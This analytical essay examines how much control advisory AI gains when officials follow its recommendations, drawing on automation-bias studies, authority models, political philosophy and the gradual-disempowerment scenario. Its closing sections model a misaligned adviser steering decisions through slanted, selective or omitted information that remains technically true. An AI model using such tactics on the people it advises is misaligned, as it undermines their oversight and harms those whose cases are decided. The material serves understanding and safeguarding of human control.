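# When AI Only Advises: How Much Control Passes to Systems Whose Recommendations People Follow

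## What advisory AI is and how its influence is measured

An advisory system is software that produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation for a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, child-protection agencies use them to sort reports of abuse and neglect, and hospitals use them to read scans and slides. More recently, officials and managers have begun to ask general-purpose language models, which will recommend a course of action on almost anything. In each case the law or the organisation's own rules give the decision to a person, but it is harder to establish whether that person actually determines the outcome.

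Bail hearings show the difficulty of measuring an advisory system's influence. Many American courts use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, part of the tool's official documentation, the PSA uses nine factors to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. A locally written table then turns the scores into suggested conditions of release. Judges usually have much other information, including the criminal history and both sides' arguments, and APPR states that the final decision always lies with the judge.

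On 11 July 2017 a San Francisco judge released Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old facing a gun charge, with conditions. The judge had a PSA score that put Mims in the band for that kind of release. Five days later Mims and another person robbed and killed a photographer, Edward French. Both were sentenced to life in prison, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*. The score was wrong because the form was marked "no" for whether Mims had served an earlier sentence, although he had served three months, ABC7 News reported. The missing points would have put him in the band for no release, according to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*.

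A correct form would therefore have changed the recommendation, but it may not have changed the decision. The judge also had the defendant's criminal record, as WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) pointed out, and could in principle have caught the mistake there. KTVU quoted a court transcript in which the judge asked for the prosecutor's position. The prosecutor said he had reviewed the assessment, and asked only for frequent check-ins if Mims went free. The score may therefore have reached the judge both on paper and through the prosecutor. It may also have made no difference, if the judge would have signed the same order with no score and no objection from the prosecution. We can't rerun the hearing without the score, and a single case, which reached the news because it ended in a killing, can't settle how much of the decision was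 the judge's own.

### Deference, overrides and rubber-stamping

Deference means adopting a recommendation because the adviser gave it, without settling the question oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own "simply because it comes from that agent". Deference is often sensible. Most patients defer to a radiologist about a shadow on a scan, and the paper accepts that deferring to software can be rational too, particularly where the software reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check.

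An override is a recorded decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The record mostly doesn't show deference, because deference looks the same as independent agreement. An official who reads the whole file and reaches a conclusion before seeing the software's matching recommendation leaves the same record as a colleague who follows the recommendation without opening the file.

The colleague was rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without an examination that could have changed the decision. People may rubber-stamp because they trust the machine, but an impossible workload will lead to the same behavior. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds on some of the targets proposed by a system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the problem was wrongful use of the system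 rather than automation bias. Incentives can also lead to rubber-stamping. The same paper cites physicians who hesitate to depart from NarxCare, an American prescription-monitoring system, because doing so may get them flagged as overprescribers.

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to give automated advice more weight than the available evidence warrants. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe people favouring a system's recommendation over their own judgment even when they have contradictory and more accurate information. The bias depends on that information being available. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction may be biased if the instruments contradict it, but not if no instruments are working.

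### Two errors, and two ways of making them

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Both terms come from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. The monitor stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

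The same monitor raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89 in 100, but people did worse with it when it failed. Researchers therefore need to measure both average accuracy and accuracy during failures to see both the benefit and the harm.

The students may have followed the computer because they didn't look at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, which showed people side by side the computer's message, the conflicting gauge reading and the reliability of each. In these scenarios, people no longer preferred the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had cut their checking short rather than weighing the gauge readings and discounting them.

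The main distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw is between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without checking contrary evidence that was within reach, while in the strong form the person knows the contrary evidence and disregards it. They regard the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as true deference. Making people look at the evidence should help with the weak form but might do little for the strong one.

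Does the strong form really occur? The Delft group's main example comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI estimate on view. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 67 adopted the AI's figure against the expert's own earlier one. In 29 of these the AI's advice helped, and in 38 it overturned a judgment that had been right, which is where the study's automation bias rate of about 7% comes from. (Performance with the AI still improved overall.)

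This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experts' contrary evidence was their own opinion from two weeks before, which they may not have remembered, and some of them would presumably have answered differently on a second look even without AI. The Delft group also address the objection that an expert who felt unsure and trusted a generally good system may have been behaving rationally. They reply that overtrust depends on how well the system performs, whatever the user's confidence. That seems right, but if so, counting the switches that went badly cannot establish overtrust on its own.

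A trust game from Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is a better case, because some participants overrode a judgment they had just made. Among those who had judged that the other player was very likely to let them down, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation, 44% cooperated. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

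### Why agreement does not measure influence

The figure organisations most often have is the agreement rate, the share of all decisions that match the system's recommendation. The switch rate is based only on cases where the person's unaided judgment differs from the advice, and it is the share of those cases in which the person changes their decision to match. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines both rates this way.

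In a hypothetical example, an official decides 100 cases and gets a yes-or-no recommendation in each. In 80 of them, the advice matches what the official would have decided unaided. In the other 20, the official switches to the advice in 12 and rejects it in 8. The final decisions match the advice in 92 cases, so the agreement rate is 92%. The switch rate is 60%, because the official switched in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice differed. The advice changed 12% of all decisions.

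None of this can be worked backwards from the 92%. Officials with very different relations to the software can all produce it:

| Cases matching the advice unaided | Switches to the advice | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 92% | 60% | 12% |
| 92 of 100 | 0 of 8 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 92% | 84% | 42% |

Let *m* be the share of cases in which the unaided judgment would have matched the advice, *s* the switch rate and *a* the agreement rate. If nobody moves away from advice they already agreed with, then *a* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. The share of decisions that the advice changed is *a* − *m*, and the switch rate is (*a* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). Both calculations require *m*, so neither figure can be worked out from an audit that reports only *a*.

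The other two figures suit different questions. For the people whose cases were decided, the relevant figure is 12%, the share who got a different outcome because the software existed. The 60% is closer to a measure of real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome regardless of who has the formal right to decide, because it covers only the cases where somebody had to give way.

Gaps this large occur in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, participants who faced a unanimous panel agreed with it in the end 91% of the time on one task, while their switch rate was 56%. Definitions of switching also differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe the "switch fraction" as the percentage of decisions in which people change their first answer, and do not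 mention restricting the count to disagreements. Read literally, that definition gives the official above a score of 12%, while the one in *Knowing About Knowing* gives 60%.

When the answer is a quantity, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which the weight was about 0.3 on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI in which it was about 0.54.

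All of these measures miss omission errors unless someone looks for them. If the software doesn't flag a case and the official therefore never opens it, the case enters the record as agreement or not at all.

### Finding out what people would have decided alone

Every measure of influence needs an estimate of *m*, which requires a comparison with decisions made without the advice. One method is to ask people for a first answer, then show them the recommendation and let them revise. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 did this. It gives each person's switch rate directly, but committing to an answer may change how people treat the advice. Some earlier experiments found that it made people less inclined to go along with the AI. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 people who predicted which university students would drop out,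 using an AI that got 4 of the 15 cases wrong. Asking for a first answer increased the acceptance of wrong advice in that task, so the direction of the effect is not settled. A more basic problem outside the laboratory is that hardly any office asks its staff to write down what they think before they see the score.

The alternative is to withhold the advice at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions on whether to require cash bail matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% of cases without it. The advice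 therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it. By the formula above, the net switch rate is about 19%, meaning that the advice shifted the decision to match the software's recommendation in roughly one in five of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it.

The word "net" is used because a randomised comparison measures only averages. If some decisions moved towards the advice and others moved away from it, the two partly cancel. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes this comparison case by case, between people who got advice and a control group who did not, and counts a case as zero when the advised group moved away from the recommendation.

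### Following good advice is not an error

A high switch rate shows that the advice has influence, which may be what the organisation wanted, but it doesn't show whether switching improved the decisions. Suppose that in the 20 disputed cases above, the advice was right in 15 and the official's first judgment was right in 5. Two officials could each switch in 12 cases, a rate of 60%, with different results. One who switches in 11 cases where the advice was right and one where it was wrong corrects 11 mistakes and introduces one. Another who switches in 7 cases where the advice was right and all 5 where it was wrong corrects 7 mistakes and introduces 5.

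Rejecting an AI's advice can also lead to errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorted each decision in an experiment by whether the participant followed the advice and whether the advice was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, and when participants overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Switching to an adviser's answer can be reasonable even when it turns out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading people by outcome, where following advice is appropriate only if it proves correct, from grading them by strategy, where following is appropriate if the adviser can be expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 70% of the time, with an adviser who is right 90% of the time and no way of telling good advice from bad, does best to always follow the advice, even though it will be wrong in one case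 out of ten. Grading by strategy is fairer to individuals but harder to apply, because it requires knowing how accurate both the person and the adviser are on cases of that kind. This is difficult in bail decisions, for example, because nobody observes how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

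### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such advice amounts to control, and each has different limits. Theoretical models show when an adviser without formal power, including one with its own aims, can steer a decision, but not how often real offices meet those conditions. Controlled experiments can measure *m* properly, and they have covered early decision aids, language models and advice that researchers deliberately slanted, but mostly with people who have little at stake. Field studies of judges and child-protection workers involve real stakes but seldom offer a clean comparison. Override records cover far more decisions than any trial, but an override rate is just one minus the agreement rate, so it is missing the same number. Evidence on officials and executives who consult language models comes mainly from surveys, disclosures and reported incidents. Accident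 investigations reconstruct single decisions in great detail, but only after something has gone wrong. They also raise the problem of the moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Courts and regulators have had to rule on when a recommendation that someone else signs already counts as the decision.

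## Whether followed advice amounts to control

Someone could accept that advice changes many of an office's decisions and still deny that the software controls anything. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the general argument behind that position in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Many writers on superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will acquire power, so they rely on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene earlier, by restricting what capable systems may do and by monitoring and auditing them. Even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the world, Kapoor argues, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast episode with him.

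According to this argument, a program that makes excellent bail recommendations is capable, but the judge has the power. If the judge stops reading the recommendations or the county cancels the contract, the program no longer affects anyone.

One objection is that control seems to lie with the adviser when the person who has the right to decide never uses it. A judge who has signed the last thousand recommendations without opening a file still has that right, but the score alone is enough to predict what will happen to the next defendant.

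Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since they treat a person's approval of each output as only one form of control among several. They also expect adoption to be slow. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from a new method to wider use into stages, including products, early adoption and adaptation, and people can refuse at each stage. But AI advice can go through those stages quickly, because an office that starts consulting a language model doesn't have to rewrite any rule about who decides.

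### How an adviser acquires real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled the difference between having the right to decide and having control over the decision in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a principal has the formal authority to choose among several projects, and an agent can only recommend. Some projects would be disastrous, so a person who can't tell them apart does better to choose none than to pick at random. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth by studying them, and the agent has probability *e*.

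An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's recommendation, because on average it beats doing nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. With *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The principal makes her own choice in 20% of cases, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act.

We can compare this with giving the agent the formal right as well, if both parties stay as well informed as before:

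| | Principal has the right to decide | Agent has the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's favourite goes ahead | 20% | 2% |
| Agent's favourite goes ahead | 72% | 90% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 8% | 8% |

This principal benefits from keeping the right to decide, but much less than the word "decide" suggests. Her knowledge limits the agent's real authority, which can't exceed 1 − *E* however good the agent becomes.

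*E* also depends on the agent, because the principal chooses how hard to study and her gain from studying depends on the agent. Let *B* be her benefit from her favourite project and *αB* her average benefit from the agent's favourite, so that *α* measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of studying, her expected benefit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Raising *E* therefore gains her *B*(1 − *αe*) per unit, and this gain shrinks as the agent becomes better informed (higher *e*) or more like-minded (higher *α*).

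Suppose that studying costs the principal *BE*²/2, so that her best choice is *E* = 1 − *αe*, and that *α* = 8/9. If the agent is informed 45% of the time, she sets *E* at 0.6 and the agent has real authority in 18% of cases. If the agent is informed 90% of the time, she lowers *E* to 0.2 and the agent has real authority in 72% of cases. The agent is informed twice as often and has four times the real authority. The principal has good reason to give up this control, and her benefit after the cost of studying rises from 0.58*B* to 0.82*B*.

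Aghion and Tirole also argue that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority. Both lower *E*, and both are common in offices where people rubber-stamp recommendations.

The model simplifies how offices work. Its principal is either fully informed or knows that she isn't, whereas officials usually know something and may misjudge how much. The 72% also includes many cases in which an informed principal would have chosen the same project, because her interests are so close to the agent's, so it isn't the share of outcomes that the agent made worse or even changed from what she would have wanted. Aghion and Tirole's agent also has a favourite project, and it would be odd to say that a risk score has one.

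### Whose power it is

Something can affect a decision without having power over it. Power usually means being able to bring about what one wants, and a scoring formula has no wants. In the San Francisco case, a wrong answer on a form changed the bail recommendation for Lamonte Mims, but nobody would say the form had power over bail.

If a judge always follows such a formula, power more plausibly lies with the people who designed it than with the formula itself. People chose the factors in the Public Safety Assessment, and local officials wrote the table of suggested conditions. Those officials can move one threshold in the table and change the recommendation for every defendant near it. A judge who always follows the table has passed real authority to them. This may be a reasonable way to set bail policy, but it differs from having a judge decide each case.

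Language models fit this account less well. Their developers influence the kinds of answers they give, but nobody writes a rule connecting each question to a recommendation, and the developers usually can't predict what a model will advise in a particular case. An official could therefore lose control without anybody else gaining it. For the person whose case is being decided, that may be worse than a transfer of power to the county, because there is nobody to persuade or vote out. An adviser with aims of its own could hold power itself, and economists model such advisers separately.

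### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose an official could refuse any recommendation but never does. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at will. For Pettit, having that capacity is itself domination. By the same reasoning, the official's unused veto is still power, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

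Pettit also describes a more benign version, which he calls virtual control. In *The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus* (1995), he imagines a cowboy who leaves the cattle alone while they keep to roughly the right path and rides in when they stray. A senior doctor who lets a good junior get on with the work has this kind of control, and an official who has accepted every recommendation for a year might have it too.

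But the cowboy is in control only if he is watching and able to turn the herd. An official who signs without reading would not notice a bad recommendation, and one with 30 seconds per case could do little about it. Whether the official has control depends on whether they would refuse if the advice were wrong. Override records can't settle this because they don't distinguish officials who agree with the advice from those who defer to it.

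Researchers can test virtual control by giving people wrong advice and seeing whether they reject it. In Skitka's flight simulator, students were free to reject instructions and had accurate gauges to check them against, yet they rejected only about a third of the false ones. So virtual control comes in degrees, and it can be weak even when nothing prevents people from rejecting the advice.

Pettit holds that only agents, including organised groups, can dominate people, so a formula can't dominate a defendant. On his view, though, a company that runs a language model could dominate people if it were able to change the model's recommendations at will and nobody could hold it to account. This would be true even if the company never changed any recommendations.

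### When deferring is rational

Deference can still be reasonable. A patient who defers to a radiologist gives up real authority over the diagnosis, but has excellent reasons for doing so.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the classic case for full deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. The directive should then replace their own weighing of those reasons, because treating it as one more consideration would mean relying partly on their own less reliable judgment. Raz was writing about directives, whereas advice ordinarily leaves the weighing to the person who receives it. But an official who treats a risk score as settling the matter is using it as a directive, even if the manual calls it advice.

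The arithmetic mostly supports Raz's view. Suppose again that a person is right 70% of the time and an adviser 90% of the time. If the person is an official answering yes-or-no questions, and the two make errors independently, they will disagree in 34 of 100 cases on average, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those. If the official overrides half of the disagreements at random, the final decisions will be right in 80 cases instead of 90. Overriding helps only if the official can pick out the disagreements in which the adviser is probably wrong.

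Raz allowed for some of these. He pointed out that a mistake can be clear without being large. For example, if exactly one number in a long column is a fraction and the total comes out whole, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. Likewise, an official who generally defers can still reject a recommendation that treats a 19-year-old as a pensioner. In a later article, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that deference is appropriate only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Few people would let a matchmaker choose their spouse, however good the matchmaker's record. A record of accuracy can't establish which public decisions people should also make for themselves.

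Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to software and argues against replacing users' own reasons with its outputs. Users often can't tell whether an opaque system took account of something they know, and a good track record may lead them to assume that it did. The system may also show none of the hesitation or inconsistency that reveals when a human expert is beyond their competence. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained verdict has no medical reasons for the decision.

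Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" account, in which the output is a reason that users add to their own. The working rule is to defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but to withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
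- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the standard for such deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

The rule would have given the judge in the Mims case grounds for doubt, since the criminal record contradicted the form, but it would have helped only if the judge had compared the two. As a safeguard, the account depends on users noticing exceptions, and only a fairly well-informed user will. Where no exception applies, Lange's user behaves much as Raz's would. The rule therefore requires people to keep *E* up when Aghion and Tirole's principal has the best reasons to let it fall. Lange expects that watching for exceptions will also keep experts in practice, but that is an empirical question, and an expert who meets a real exception once a month might lose the skill anyway.

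### The argument for a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from single offices to civilisation. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these institutions need human workers. In the paper's scenario, as AI takes over more of the work, including the decisions, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve human interests. This doesn't require a coup or an AI that seeks power. Competition makes it hard to resist, because a firm whose managers check every recommendation may lose to one whose managers approve them without checking.

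Aghion and Tirole's principal can always go back to studying the projects. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that a society could not reverse course, because people would already have lost the influence they needed to do so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, similarly fears that "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

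Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that in the scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, so Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. There is some sign of this already in a Reuters/Ipsos survey, cited by Castro, in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. But people can see a data centre, while an official's deference looks like agreement in the records, which gives opponents much less to organise against. Jedlička's reply therefore seems stronger for jobs and infrastructure than for advice.

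*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, meaning it pursues what people want. Its reasons are that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that better decisions "could increase our effective control of the situation". Here "control" means getting the results one wants, whoever makes the choices. Aghion and Tirole's principal gains control in this sense as her own share of the choices falls from 60% to 20%. But her gain depends on *α* staying high, and a principal who has stopped looking would have trouble noticing if it dropped.

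AI advisers might also help people keep their influence. A minister could ask a capable and honest model whether a proposed arrangement would leave elected officials powerless, and presumably few would go ahead if the answer were yes. This would work only if the model's advice were sound and the minister could bear the consequences of refusing while rivals accepted.

### The dispute of November 2026

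AI companies began arguing publicly about these questions in November 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had laid the groundwork in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He urged his audience to reject the industry's expectation that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

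In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that people would often want to keep control themselves, even where AI would decide better.

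Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and Castro reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he opposed letting AI govern but saw clear benefits, in many cases, in letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its original article.

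The dispute was mostly about whether to give AI formal authority, which advisory systems don't need. These systems also make it hard to draw Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks. Software can do the whole task of estimating whether a defendant will return to court. If the judge then signs whatever order the estimate implies, the estimate has settled a question of government, even though the judge's formal authority hasn't changed.

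## Models of an adviser with aims of its own

Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal accepts the agent's recommendation because it is better than doing nothing. Their model is mainly about who is informed, and less about how an agent might slant a recommendation to get its way. Other economists have studied that problem directly, asking what an adviser who wants a particular outcome can achieve when the listener knows less but is free to ignore the advice. Their answers bear on the misaligned adviser, meaning an AI adviser that pursues aims its users or overseers do not share, although economists developed the two older models below with lobbyists, consultants and prosecutors in mind.

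### What a biased adviser can credibly say

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). It covers what economists call cheap talk, which is advice that takes no effort or expense to give and that the listener can't check.

Suppose an official must set a programme's budget between nothing and $100 million. The programme needs an amount *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the official's adviser knows *t*. The official wants the budget *y* to be as close to *t* as possible and loses (*y* − *t*)² by missing. The adviser wants it close to *t* + *b* and loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both know the bias *b*. If *b* is 1/20, the adviser always wants $5 million more than the programme needs.

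If the official believed the adviser's exact figures, the adviser would add $5 million every time and get the budget it wanted, so the official has reason not to believe them. Vaguer statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the intervals from two conditions. First, an official who learns only that *t* lies in some interval does best to choose the midpoint. Second, an adviser who finds *t* exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred one, it would also send that message when *t* was just across the boundary in the other interval. The adviser's preferred choice at the boundary, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between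 the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it.

With *b* = 1/20 each interval is 1/5 longer than the last. Three intervals of length *L*, *L* + 1/5 and *L* + 2/5 must add up to 1, so *L* is 2/15 and the cut-offs fall at 2/15 and 7/15. In money:

| Message | What the programme needs | Budget the official sets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $13.3 million | $6.7 million |
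| Middle | $13.3 million to $46.7 million | $30 million |
| High | Above $46.7 million | $73.3 million |

Suppose an adviser knows that the programme needs $10 million but wants it to get $15 million. The middle message would lead to $30 million, which is further from $15 million than the $6.7 million that the low message would bring, so the adviser admits that the need is low. The messages are believable because they are too coarse to allow a small exaggeration.

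There is no room for a fourth message. Even if the lowest interval shrank to nothing, the other three would need lengths of 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5, which add up to more than 1. By the same reasoning, two messages fit only if 4*b* is less than 1, so an adviser with a bias of 1/4 or more conveys nothing. Three messages is the maximum here, but the adviser may use fewer, because the model typically has several equilibria, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) point out in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. In one of them, the official ignores all advice, so the adviser has no reason to say anything informative.

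On average, the adviser gains nothing from its bias. The official chooses the average need given the message, so over many programmes the budgets average $50 million, as they would with an honest adviser. But the bias makes the adviser's messages less informative. With three messages, the official's expected squared error is about 19% of what it would be with no advice. At a bias of 1/10, only two messages are possible, with a cut-off at 3/10, and the figure rises to 37%. The lost information hurts the adviser too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, note that the adviser's expected loss equals the official's plus *b*², so it would be better off if it could prove that it was telling the truth.

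This result is fairly comforting for anyone supervising an adviser, but it depends on the official knowing *b*. An official who thought the adviser was unbiased would accept the padded figures and overspend by $5 million nearly every time.

### Choosing what the listener finds out

Some advisers can't lie, or would be caught if they did. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) distinguishes cheap talk from models in which an adviser can withhold information but not falsify it.

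An adviser may gain little by withholding information. Suppose the budget adviser can either prove what the programme needs or stay silent. The official gives the same budget to every programme whose adviser stays silent, based on the average need among them. Any adviser whose programme needs more than that will speak up. This lowers the average among those still silent and gives more of them a reason to speak, until the official can take silence to mean that the programme needs nothing.

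But that argument works only if the official knows the adviser has the figure. Someone who asks a language model for the case for and against a policy can't tell whether the model withheld a drawback or never considered it. Slanted advice, which favours one outcome through what it recommends, omits or emphasises, can then consist entirely of true statements.

An adviser may also be able to choose what information is gathered. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

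With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. If he incriminated 29 innocent people instead there would be no tie, and he would get 59 convictions.)

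The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. Nobody has lied to her, and she has made no error in reasoning.

She hasn't gained anything either. Her verdict is right in 70 cases, 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, and she would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, and it badly harms the 30 innocent people who are convicted because of it.

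By the measures used in the earlier example of the official with 100 cases, the judge's agreement rate is 100%. Her switch rate is also 100%, because without the evidence she would have acquitted all 60 people she convicted. The advice changed 60% of her decisions. Yet she shows no automation bias, since she gives the evidence exactly the weight it warrants. Training her to be more sceptical of the prosecutor wouldn't help, because she is already as sceptical as she should be.

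A stricter standard of proof would help by limiting how many convictions the prosecutor can obtain. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *p*, the prosecutor can get at most a share 0.3/*p* of defendants convicted. At *p* = 0.5 this is the original 60%. At 0.9 it falls to 33%, with about three innocent people convicted in every 100 cases, and at 0.4 it rises to 75%. An adviser likewise needs less real evidence for each recommendation when the listener is easy to convince.

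Evidence of her own would also help the judge. Suppose she has a free test that is right 80% of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Using only this test, she would convict 38 defendants in 100. Applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to this case shows that the prosecutor's best investigation would raise that to about 43. His influence shrinks from 60 extra convictions to about five, although the judge still gains no accuracy from him beyond what her own test provides.

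The prosecutor succeeds only because he cannot lie. If he could, he would say "guilty" every time and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would serve the adviser better than a well-chosen investigation with an honest report, so no adviser facing this judge could win convictions in more than 60% of cases. They note that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience is probably not fully rational. Experimenters can test for this, because people who do worse with slanted advice than with no advice are not behaving like this judge.

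These models' assumptions suit a risk score with published factors better than a language model. Whoever sets the score's threshold for "high risk" is choosing how many harmless people will get that label, and a court can find out the number. When a language model reviews a long case file, it selects which documents to open and what to search for, and the official who reads the summary usually sees little of this.

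*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) also supports the concern. It analyses an adviser who must spend resources to acquire information. The adviser passes on everything she learns, so any bias lies in what she chose to study, and an official who checked each of her statements would find nothing wrong.

Keeping the right to decide can improve an expert's choice of what to study, according to Deimen and Szalay (2017). An expert who is handed the decision studies only what matters to the expert. If the decision-maker keeps it, they will discount advice based on such one-sided study, which gives the expert a reason to study questions that are useful to both. When this incentive is strong enough, taking advice is better than delegating. Formal authority can therefore be worth keeping even for an official who seldom departs from the advice, provided that the official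 really would discount one-sided advice.

### Reliance that grows with use

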